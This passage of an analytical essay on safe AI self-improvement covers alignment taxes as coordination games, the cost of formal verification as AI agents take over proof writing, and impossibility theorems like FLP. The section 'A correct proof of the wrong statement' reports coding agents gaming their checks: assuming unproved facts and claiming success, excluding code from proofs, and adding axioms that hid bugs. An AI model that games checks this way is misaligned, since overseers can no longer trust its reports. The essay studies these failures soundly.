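| **Start** | $1 - 2r$ | $1 - r$ |
| **Do not start** | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting gives a player $1 - r$ more than not starting, whatever the rival does, so both players start whenever $r$ is below 1. If both start, each receives $1 - 2r$, which is negative when $r$ is above ½. When $r$ is between ½ and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had started. In Conitzer's example $r$ is ¾, and each player loses ½. When $r$ is ¼ both players gain by starting, and when it is 3/2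 neither has any reason to start.

The result changes if the two risks are the same risk. Suppose self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second attempt adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Someone living there alone would never light a candle. But if the neighbour already lights candles, the house will burn down anyway if it is going to, so one may as well enjoy candles too. With $r$ at 3/2, it is an equilibrium for neither player to start and also for both to start, although each loses ½ if both do. Each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

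The players in the flammable house example can only start or hold back, but we can adapt the example to include an alignment tax. Suppose two developers will both go ahead, each for a benefit of 1, and each can make its own system safe by paying 0.01. If one or both don't pay, each suffers an expected damage of 0.5. Each ends with 0.99 if both pay and 0.5 if neither does, while a developer that pays alone ends with 0.49. It is therefore rational to pay if the other developer will pay and to refuse if it will refuse, however small the tax is.

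In such a situation, even if a safeguard's alignment tax is reduced, each developer still needs a reason to expect the other to adopt the safeguard. Christiano therefore separates work on reducing the tax from work on getting developers to bear it, for example through persuasion or coordination.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic explained the withdrawal by pointing to the case where one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on. That developer is in the position of the player who ends with 0.49. In August Anthropic supported a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated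 pacing" across the industry. Verification matters because neither side has reason to slow down on the basis of a promise it can't check.

The pauses of 2026 show that competition does not always prevent a developer from accepting an alignment tax alone. OpenAI stopped some of its training with no agreement in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign and argued that laboratories need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length. It also quotes the view that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. OpenAI paused just after its own agents had broken into another company, when the damage from carrying on was easy to see. The pause is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a permanent overhead, such as the 20% for monitoring,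 which a rival can avoid for as long as nothing goes wrong.

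## What proof costs when the general problem is undecidable

Software verification is a good place to check whether undecidability makes proof expensive. The general problem is undecidable, yet engineers have proved particular programs correct for decades, and some have kept detailed records of what the work cost. CSER pointed to one such proof, of an operating system, in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues.

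### Making a program provable

Engineers can write the program they want in a form they know how to reason about. Suppose a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$. It starts with $i$ and $\text{total}$ both at 0. As long as $i < n$, it adds 1 to $i$ and then adds the new $i$ to the total. Testing can never cover every $n$, but a short proof can. The programmer annotates the loop with an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass:

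$$\text{total} = \frac{i(i+1)}{2}.$$

The invariant, that the total equals $i(i+1)/2$, is true at the start, when both sides are 0. Each pass adds $i+1$ to the total. If the invariant is true before a pass, the new total is $(i+1)(i+2)/2$, so the invariant is still true for the new value of $i$. When the loop stops, $i$ equals $n$, so the total is $n(n+1)/2$. A tool can check these steps automatically. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every loop.

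Another way to make proofs easier is to restrict the programming language. SPARK, for example, is a subset of Ada that tools can analyse formally, and companies use it for software that must not fail.

A tool can also leave some programs undecided. One that tracks only whether each number is positive, negative or zero can prove that the product of two negative numbers is positive. But it cannot determine the sign of $5 - 3$, so it may warn of an error that never happens. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes such methods as sound but liable to false alarms. A gate that demands proofs makes the same compromise, so it may reject a safe change that it cannot prove safe.

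### Solvers for hard problems

Termination provers solve the halting problem for many ordinary loops. They look for a quantity that is always a whole number, never drops below 0, and gets smaller with every pass. In the adding program, $n - i$ is such a quantity when $n$ is a positive whole number. It cannot shrink forever, so the loop must stop. Provers usually search for quantities with a simple form, such as a sum of multiples of the program's variables, and may return "unknown" if they find none.

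Termination provers fail on a loop that takes a positive whole number and, until it reaches 1, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. Nobody has proved that the loop stops for every starting number, but this doesn't make the provers any less reliable on other loops.

SAT solvers work on a problem that is decidable but, as far as anyone knows, takes exponential time in the worst case. Given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, the solver must find values that satisfy all of them or show that none exist. With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, too many to try one by one. Instead, the solver picks a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it records a new condition that rules out the choices that caused it.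 Suppose that whenever $a$ is true, one condition requires $b$ to be true and another requires $b$ to be false. Setting $a$ to true leads to a contradiction, so the solver records that $a$ is false, which eliminates half of the combinations.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue contains three numbers of the same colour with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. There are $2^{7825}$ colourings, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

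Some problems are hard for a particular method of proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning most SAT solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show that $n+1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only $n$ holes. But a method that can add up inequalities has a short proof of the same fact.

Many program verifiers rely on SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and other kinds of data. Donaldson explains that these solvers can be fragile, so renaming a variable may make a proof that used to succeed run out of time. Engineers working on a verified authorization system at Amazon Web Services reported that the problem grew with the size of their code and eventually delayed deployments. These delays came from the solvers' search strategies, which people can improve.

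### What seL4 cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts it at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the team completed its first proof in 2009. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

The team proved that this C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes further proofs that the machine code matches the C, and that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or learning data without permission. All of these proofs assume that the hardware, hand-written assembly code, boot code and cache management are correct.

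Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving that the C code was correct took 20.5. About 9 of those 20.5 went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The total cost was \$362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, or \$127 per line, including the proof. The industry's rule of thumb for a conventional certification process that gives less assurance was \$1,000 per line.

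The first stage of the proof also led the team to make about 500 changes to the kernel's specifications and design. Roughly half corrected errors, and the rest made the proof easier. The verified kernel was slower too, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why they could not verify the faster version, so the slowdown was not a necessary result of verification.

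For a system that keeps modifying itself, the effort of re-verifying it after each change may matter more than the effort of the first proof. The seL4 team found that small, local changes were easy to re-verify. But one new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke so many properties the proof relied on that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period it found small defects in every kind of unverified code, and in its assumptions about compilers and hardware.

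### Proofs written by AI models

Most of the cost of seL4 was skilled labour, much of which AI models can now do. Donaldson, who spent twelve years trying to make formal methods work on large programs before turning mainly to testing, saw a sudden, large improvement in the models of late 2025.

Benchmarks show the same trend. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs for which a model has to supply the missing proof annotations. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best score on it rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later. Writing both the program and the proof from a specification was harder for models. The share of these tasks that at least one tested model solved was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs. A developer who uses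 only one model should expect a lower success rate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best single model's score for Verus as 30.9%.

By mid-2026 a coding agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas at the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). It could try each lemma up to thirty times and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in other, mostly easier collections. However, people had already written the Iris lemma statements, arranged them in a workable order, and published proofs that the model may have seen in training.

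Agents do worse when they have to organise the work themselves. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and prove the code for each of 43 software projects. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. The failures were clustered in specifications that depended on the same few missing ideas. If they had been spread at random, the best agent would almost never have completed a project of average size, which was about 63 specifications.

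Sometimes the agents made their task easier by writing simpler programs. In five cases they replaced a reference algorithm with a slower one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 of them. When they had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. The simpler programs were easier to prove correct but somewhat less efficient, much as with seL4.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify a complete kernel. They chose xv6, a Unix-like teaching system of 6,657 lines that wasn't designed to be verified. Their result weakens the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that verification works only for highly restricted programs. The project took 102 days and cost less than \$3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and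 proofs, or 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. The length of the proofs matters less than it used to, because people don't have to read proofs that a proof checker can check.

The \$3,000 does not include the time of the two researchers, who typed 6,058 prompts and were heavily involved in designing the main abstractions. If both had worked on nothing else for 102 days, the labour would have come to 204 person-days, or roughly a tenth as much per line as the seL4-specific proofs. The comparison is rough because the seL4 theorems, unlike the xv6 theorem, cover information leaks between programs, while xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs harder. Flat-rate subscriptions also hide the cost of computing. The agents processed 174 billion tokens of input, nearly all of it from a cache, and that input would cost about \$17,000 even at ten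 cents per million tokens.

Maintaining proofs also came to take less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs for 26 new versions of the xv6 source code. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, although most updates only had to account for code that had moved to new addresses. The longest took 12.2 hours and involved a change to what the code was supposed to do.

The agents failed when the researchers had not fully understood the problem themselves. In one case, an agent kept adding lemmas about every instruction a user's program might run. The researchers had to stop it, discard its work and restart with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

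A German security company, secunet, also reports large savings. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote encryption and communication software in SPARK, for which the tools discharged 49,280 proof obligations. One component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took six weeks to write and verify a comparable one. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison only illustrative. For most of the software, including that component, the proofs rule out run-time errors such as reading outside a block of memory, but don't show that the code computes the right answer.

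### A correct proof of the wrong statement

One of secunet's components implements SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent put two inputs in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification included the order. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich came close to a similar mistake with a theorem that xv6's files survive a power failure. The agents had proved a version that assumed the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so the theorem was empty. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They found out when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

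Agents may also weaken a statement when they can't prove it. Philipp's agent told the prover to assume the facts that remained unproved, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. One of the agents working on xv6 changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Of the specifications that the best agent left unsolved in *Vero*, the graders rejected 14% as cheating. A proof checker can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether to accept those assumptions.

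That takes much less reading than the proof would, but the main xv6 theorem still depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. A reader who understood all of them would learn only which outputs the theorem allows. A computer that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond.

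The description of the hardware can also be wrong. In 77 tests, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 35 differences between their model and three reference systems. For example, their model completed disk requests in the order it received them, while one reference system sometimes changed the order. They corrected the model and revised the proof of the disk driver. They also found an error in the official formal description of the processor. Such tests cannot show that no mismatches remain.

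### Neural networks

Each step of a neural network is simple arithmetic, but the number of cases grows very quickly. Many networks are built from units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Once we know which units are giving 0, the rest of the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. A single layer of $n$ such units with $d$ inputs divides the possible inputs into at most

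$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

regions, each with its own formula. With 2 inputs and 32 units there are at most 529 regions, and a computer could check them all. With 100 inputs and 1,000 units there can be more than $10^{139}$.

Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of checking every region. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a simple method calculates that $x - x$ lies between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as independent. These errors build up from layer to layer until the method can no longer prove anything useful. Agarwal's experiment with 32 hidden units used guaranteed bounds calculated this way.

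In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLU units is NP-complete. They also verified properties of an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, whose networks each had five inputs and 300 units. By 2022 an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but GPT-3, released in 2020, has more than a thousand times as many.

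The properties were also narrow. A typical one is that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a particular photograph will change the label the network gives it. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to other photographs. For a language model, even stating the property is difficult. For example, nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the texts that would help someone build a weapon.

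A laboratory can still prove things about the software around a network. The xv6 theorem covers unverified programs that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Whatever such a program does, the kernel stays intact and the program can change only files it already has access to. Nobody has to analyse the program itself, as with the interpreter that skips every harmful instruction. But a sandboxed program can print anything on the screen, so the theorem doesn't protect against a program that persuades its user to do something harmful.

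### Which limits are theorems

Only some of these limits are theorems:

| Limit | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No checker that always decides is right about every program | Theorem | Nothing, unless the specification of the task changes |
| No method checks every network quickly | Theorem, under a widely believed assumption | Networks designed to be easy to check could avoid the worst cases |
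| A specification may not express what people want | Not a computability result | Review and testing can reduce the errors |
| A model of the hardware may be wrong | Not a computability result | Tests against real machines can reduce the errors |
| Nobody can state most safety requirements for a language model formally | Unsolved problem | New research, or a narrower requirement |
| Verification tools cannot handle the largest networks | Unsolved problem | Better tools or different networks |

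The problems with specifications and hardware would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem, because no proof can show that a formal statement matches an informal goal or that a model matches a real machine.

Verifying a kernel took many person-years in 2009 and about a hundred days in 2026. Undecidability cannot explain the difference, because Rice's theorem was equally true in both years. The effort fell because better tools were available and AI agents wrote the proofs. This drop does not contradict the theorem, but it undermines the claim that undecidability determines how much work it takes to check the programs people actually write. A rise in effort would not have supported that claim unless someone had shown that the extra work came from undecidable cases and not from larger programs or more ambitious specifications.

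## Which evidence bears on each kind of claim

Impossibility theorems, asymptotic trade-offs and alignment taxes are three kinds of claim about safe self-improvement. They differ in logical form, so different observations support or defeat them. For example, the fact that proofs are becoming easier to produce is evidence about alignment taxes, but not about the other two.

| Kind of claim | Logical form | What supports it | What defeats it | What is irrelevant |
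|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle impossibility | Under assumptions $A$, nothing meets specification $S$ | A valid proof | An error in the proof or, for a particular system, an assumption that does not hold | What present systems cost, and how fast computers become |
| Asymptotic trade-off | As $n$ grows without bound, keeping one good forces a loss of another at a proved rate | A valid proof and, for a particular run, measured parameters that make the loss large before the run ends | An error in the proof or, for a particular run, parameters that keep the loss small until the run is over | The limit by itself, if nobody has measured the parameters |
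| Alignment tax | With method $M$, a safe system costs $x$ more than the best unsafe alternative | Measurements of both systems, repeated across methods and over time | A cheaper method with the same protection, or a fairer comparison | A proof that no method works in every case, or the lack of one |

### Answering a proof

To rebut an impossibility theorem, a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or show that one of its assumptions does not fit the case. A long record of successful products cannot refute a valid proof. Dardashti (2021) notes in *No-Go Theorems* that impossibility theorems have stopped whole research programmes in physics, so it matters whether their assumptions fit.

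One such theorem, by John von Neumann, seemed to rule out any theory in which hidden properties of particles determine the results of quantum measurements. The mathematics was correct, but von Neumann assumed that certain averages add up in the hidden theory as they do in quantum mechanics, and a hidden theory need not have this feature. John Bell argued that the theorems of this kind then available were far from showing what people took them to show (*Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, 2013).

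An impossibility claim is much weaker without a proof, even if experts find it obvious. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, describes a problem in which $n$ processes, or running programs, take turns using a resource and communicate only through one shared variable. If there is a limit on how often others can overtake a waiting process, the variable needs at least $n+1$ different values.

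If the only requirement is that no process waits forever, about $n/2$ values are enough. Lynch and her colleagues discovered this when they tried to prove that about $n$ were necessary and instead found a complicated algorithm that needs only about half as many. They had thought $n$ were necessary because, with fewer values, the processes cannot each leave a distinct mark. For 100 processes, limiting overtaking takes at least 101 values, while ensuring that no process waits forever takes about 50.

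Researchers could prove such results only after stating exactly what counted as a correct solution and which designs were allowed. According to Lynch, earlier papers had each solved a slightly different version of the problem. Claims about "safe self-improvement" often have the same defect.

### Six questions about a theorem

Even a valid theorem may not constrain the system someone has in mind. Six questions help to determine whether it does:

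1. Do the theorem's definitions match the words in the claim?
2. Does the claim keep the theorem's quantifiers in the same order?
3. Does the process under discussion actually produce the hard cases, either by chance or because something searches for them?
4. Does a version of the theorem survive when time, memory and the number of cases are finite?
5. How large are the constants?
6. What does it cost to relax each assumption or requirement?

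A theorem's definitions can fit the question in one setting but not in another. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) argues that some theorems that are striking in the foundations of quantum mechanics do not limit the machines we can build to imitate quantum statistics by classical means.

A problem that is undecidable in general can be easy in a finite version. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate whose rules have only 72 possible inputs. A program checked five requirements on all of them, including that the system being improved cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. In a test on a small model, self-improvement under this gate raised accuracy on unseen questions from 20% to 70%. The program's check covers only how the gate responds to the evidence it receives, so it would not detect a misleading accuracy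 score.

The question about relaxation matters because an impossibility theorem shows that at least one of its assumptions must be dropped, but not which one, as *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues that many such theorems are valuable because they guide researchers towards alternatives. For self-improvement, Moser and colleagues say it is an open problem which restriction restores which guarantee.

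### The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

Computer networks are a good test of these questions because engineers have worked with an impossibility theorem about them for four decades. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network if even one process may crash. The problem arises in databases spread over several machines, which must either all record a transaction or all discard it. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) explains that the result was surprising because it takes only one failure, of a very simple kind.

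In the theorem's model, each process starts with a vote of 0 or 1. All processes that decide must choose the same value, both values must be possible outcomes, and at least one process must eventually decide. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but it can delay a message for any length of time. The processes have no synchronised clocks. If one process stops sending messages, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow.

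A state of the whole system is open if both outcomes are still possible, and settled if only one is. Suppose some protocol always reaches a decision, even if one process crashes.

1. At least one starting state is open. We can turn any set of votes into any other by changing one vote at a time. If every starting state were settled, changing a single process's vote would at some point switch the outcome from 0 to 1. But that process might crash before it sends anything. The others would then behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.
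2. From any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the system open. Otherwise, there would be a point at which the outcome depended on whether some other step came before the delivery. If the step and the delivery involve different processes, their order makes no difference. If they involve the same process, the others must be able to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But its delayed steps could still lead to either outcome, so the others cannot have decided.
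3. The network can therefore deliver every message, and every process can keep taking steps, without the system ever reaching a decision.

This run never ends even though no process crashes, because any one process could crash and the others must be ready to continue without it.

*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) observes that people routinely cite the FLP theorem as proof that "distributed consensus is impossible", although it concerns one specific model. That model is "asynchronous", meaning that delays have no limit, whereas most real networks deliver most messages within a predictable time. The theorem also shows only that every protocol has some run that never reaches a decision, so a protocol may still finish quickly in every run that actually occurs.

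A run continues forever only if the network delays the right message just before every decision. Ordinary congestion is unlikely to do this for long, but an attacker who controls the network might.

A finite version of the theorem still holds. If we cut off the endless run after a million steps, the system has still not decided, so no protocol in this model can guarantee a decision by a deadline. Fischer and colleagues also infer that every asynchronous protocol for committing transactions has a "window of vulnerability", during which a delay at one process can make the whole system wait indefinitely. Engineers had already seen such windows in the protocols they used, and the theorem shows that no redesign within the model will remove them. But it contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how often a real system will stall or for how long.

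### What working protocols give up

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results do not rule out solving such problems in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements on the solution.

Protocols for unreliable networks usually keep agreement and relax the guarantee of finishing. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) describes this compromise, in which no two honest processes ever decide differently, but the network may keep the system waiting forever. Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols, finish once the network is stable for long enough. Such protocols usually assume partial synchrony, which *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) defines as delays that vary unpredictably but eventually stay within known limits.

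This approach requires extra machines and some waiting. Paxos and Raft need a majority of the machines for each decision, so it takes three machines to survive one crash and five to survive two. If the machine that coordinates decisions crashes, the others wait for a timeout before they replace it. With a one-second timeout, the system stops for at least a second after such a crash. A ten-millisecond timeout shortens the pause, but the others may then replace a working coordinator whenever its messages are slightly late.

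A protocol can also flip coins. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives an example with two processes that prefer different values. If one of them picks a new preference at random, it has a 50% chance of matching the other. After 20 such attempts, the chance that they still disagree is about one in a million. The protocol finishes with probability 1, but it isn't guaranteed to finish by any deadline. Larger groups may wait much longer. If ten processes each flip their own coin, all ten match only once in 512 rounds on average, so some later protocols give the processes a shared coin.

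Lynch and Sastry (2015), in *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors*, study failure detectors, which are services that report, possibly unreliably, which processes have crashed. A sufficiently powerful detector makes agreement possible. But nobody can build such a detector within the original model, since that would contradict the theorem, so in practice the detector needs timing assumptions.

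Restricting when crashes happen can also guarantee that a protocol finishes. Fischer and colleagues give one that always finishes if a majority of processes are running at the start and none crashes afterwards. With nine machines, four can be down from the start, but the guarantee no longer holds if even one machine might crash during the run.

Systems like Paxos give up the guarantee whose failure does less harm. A bank can usually tolerate a short delay better than two machines that record different balances for the same account. A gate that gives up completeness but keeps soundness reflects a similar tradeoff, because rejecting a good update usually does less harm than accepting a dangerous one. But designers often cannot define a dangerous update as exactly as they can define agreement on a 0 or a 1, so they may be unable to keep soundness as reliably as Paxos keeps agreement.

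### What rules out a 100% guarantee

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results and conjectures that bear on AI, and sort them by the mechanism behind each limit:

- **Deduction:** nobody can prove or compute everything that is true. Rice's and Löb's theorems belong here.
- **Indistinguishability:** different causes can produce the same data.
- **Induction:** many models fit any finite set of observations.
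- **Trade-offs:** several goods cannot all reach their maximum at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules.
- **Intractability:** a solution exists but takes too much time, memory or human understanding.

This classification identifies the source of a limit, but not the kind of evidence that would show the limit matters in practice. It counts Arrow's theorem as a trade-off, although the theorem is an exact impossibility result in which no quantity grows without bound. Its intractability category includes both asymptotic results and the limits of human understanding. It has no category for alignment taxes, because they are costs rather than theorems.

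Brcic and Yampolskiy also record which results have proofs and what qualifications apply. They list Rice's and Löb's theorems as proven without qualification. They list the claim that people cannot control a superior intelligence as proven only "under degenerate conditions". That proof assumes an agent that takes every order literally, and it relies on self-contradictory orders, such as an order to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to controlling another person, or even oneself. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that AI is especially hard to control.

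The paper concludes that nobody can prove a system 100% safe, though probabilistic guarantees are attainable. It gives two reasons. The first is the limits of deduction, which rule out a method that certifies every system but allow proofs about particular programs, such as seL4. The second is that we do not know the axioms of the physical world. This rules out a 100% guarantee for anything we build, including a bridge, so it does not show that AI systems are harder to make safe than other machines.

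### When less than 100% is enough

Brcic and Yampolskiy go on to ask how much certainty is enough, and compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs a tiny probability. For self-improvement the answer also depends on the number of updates, because small risks accumulate. If each update independently has a probability $p$ of being a bad one that the gate accepts, the chance of at least one bad acceptance in $n$ updates is

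$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the chance is about 1% over 10 updates, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Over 10,000 updates it exceeds 99.99%.

Whether a 63% chance of accepting at least one bad update is tolerable depends on how much damage a bad update does. A laboratory with this gate should expect about one bad acceptance in 1,000 updates. If a bad update takes a day to reverse, the laboratory should expect to lose about a day. If a bad update is catastrophic and irreversible, the laboratory faces a 63% chance of catastrophe.

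Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore want people to be able to undo what a system does. Suppose the laboratory keeps the previous version and reverses 99% of bad updates before they do lasting harm. The risk of lasting harm falls to 0.001% per update, or about 1% over 1,000 updates. Tests alone can hardly establish a rate that low, because a laboratory would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%. In such cases a proof may be worth the effort even if it covers only part of the system.

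The 63% figure also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the gate is broken from the start and accepts a bad update every time, and a 99.9% chance that it never does. Each update still has a 0.1% chance of being a bad acceptance, but the chance of at least one bad acceptance in 1,000 updates is now also 0.1%. If the gate is broken, however, the laboratory accepts 1,000 bad updates.

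The error rate may also rise during a run if the system learns to predict the gate or if an accepted update weakens it. The formula also doesn't cover proxy drift, because in that case the gate makes no errors by its own measure.

### Three readings of "must fall behind"

The claim that "a developer that insists on safe self-improvement must fall behind" can be read as an in-principle impossibility. On that reading, it implies that no developer who meets a stated safety specification will ever keep pace with the best unsafe rival, whatever tools it has, so a single safe system that kept pace would refute it.

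None of the theorems about gates proves this, because a sound gate that has to reject a good update may still accept a substitute for it.

If the claim is read as an asymptotic trade-off, it predicts a gap that depends on the number of updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* gives an example in which the separation between safe and unsafe updates and the total risk budget are both 1. If every proposal is safe, the best classifier accepts about 9 updates in 100 steps, 18 in 1,000 and 33 in 10,000. Each time the run becomes ten times longer, a rival that accepts everything gets ten times as many updates, while a developer using the classifier gets less than twice as many.

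If the separation were greater, the gap would stay small for longer before it widened. The prediction would not apply to a developer that stopped early or switched to a gate outside the theorem's assumptions. It would be wrong if the gap did not widen on a run where the assumptions held and the measured parameters implied that it should.

If the claim is about an alignment tax, the gap should depend on methods, so two developers with the same safety standard but different tools would fall behind by different amounts. A less burdensome safeguard would narrow the gap, and a stricter one might widen it. A rule that placed the same burden on every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the burden. Saying that the safer developer "must" fall behind would be too strong, because accidents can set a rival back more than safeguards set back the safer developer.

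The fact that a safe developer has fallen behind does not show whether the gap is unavoidable or due to current engineering. If the gap narrows when the developer adopts better tools and keeps the same safety standard, at least part of it was due to engineering. If the gap stays the same through several changes of tools, that is a reason to look for an impossibility theorem, but it does not prove that the gap is unavoidable.
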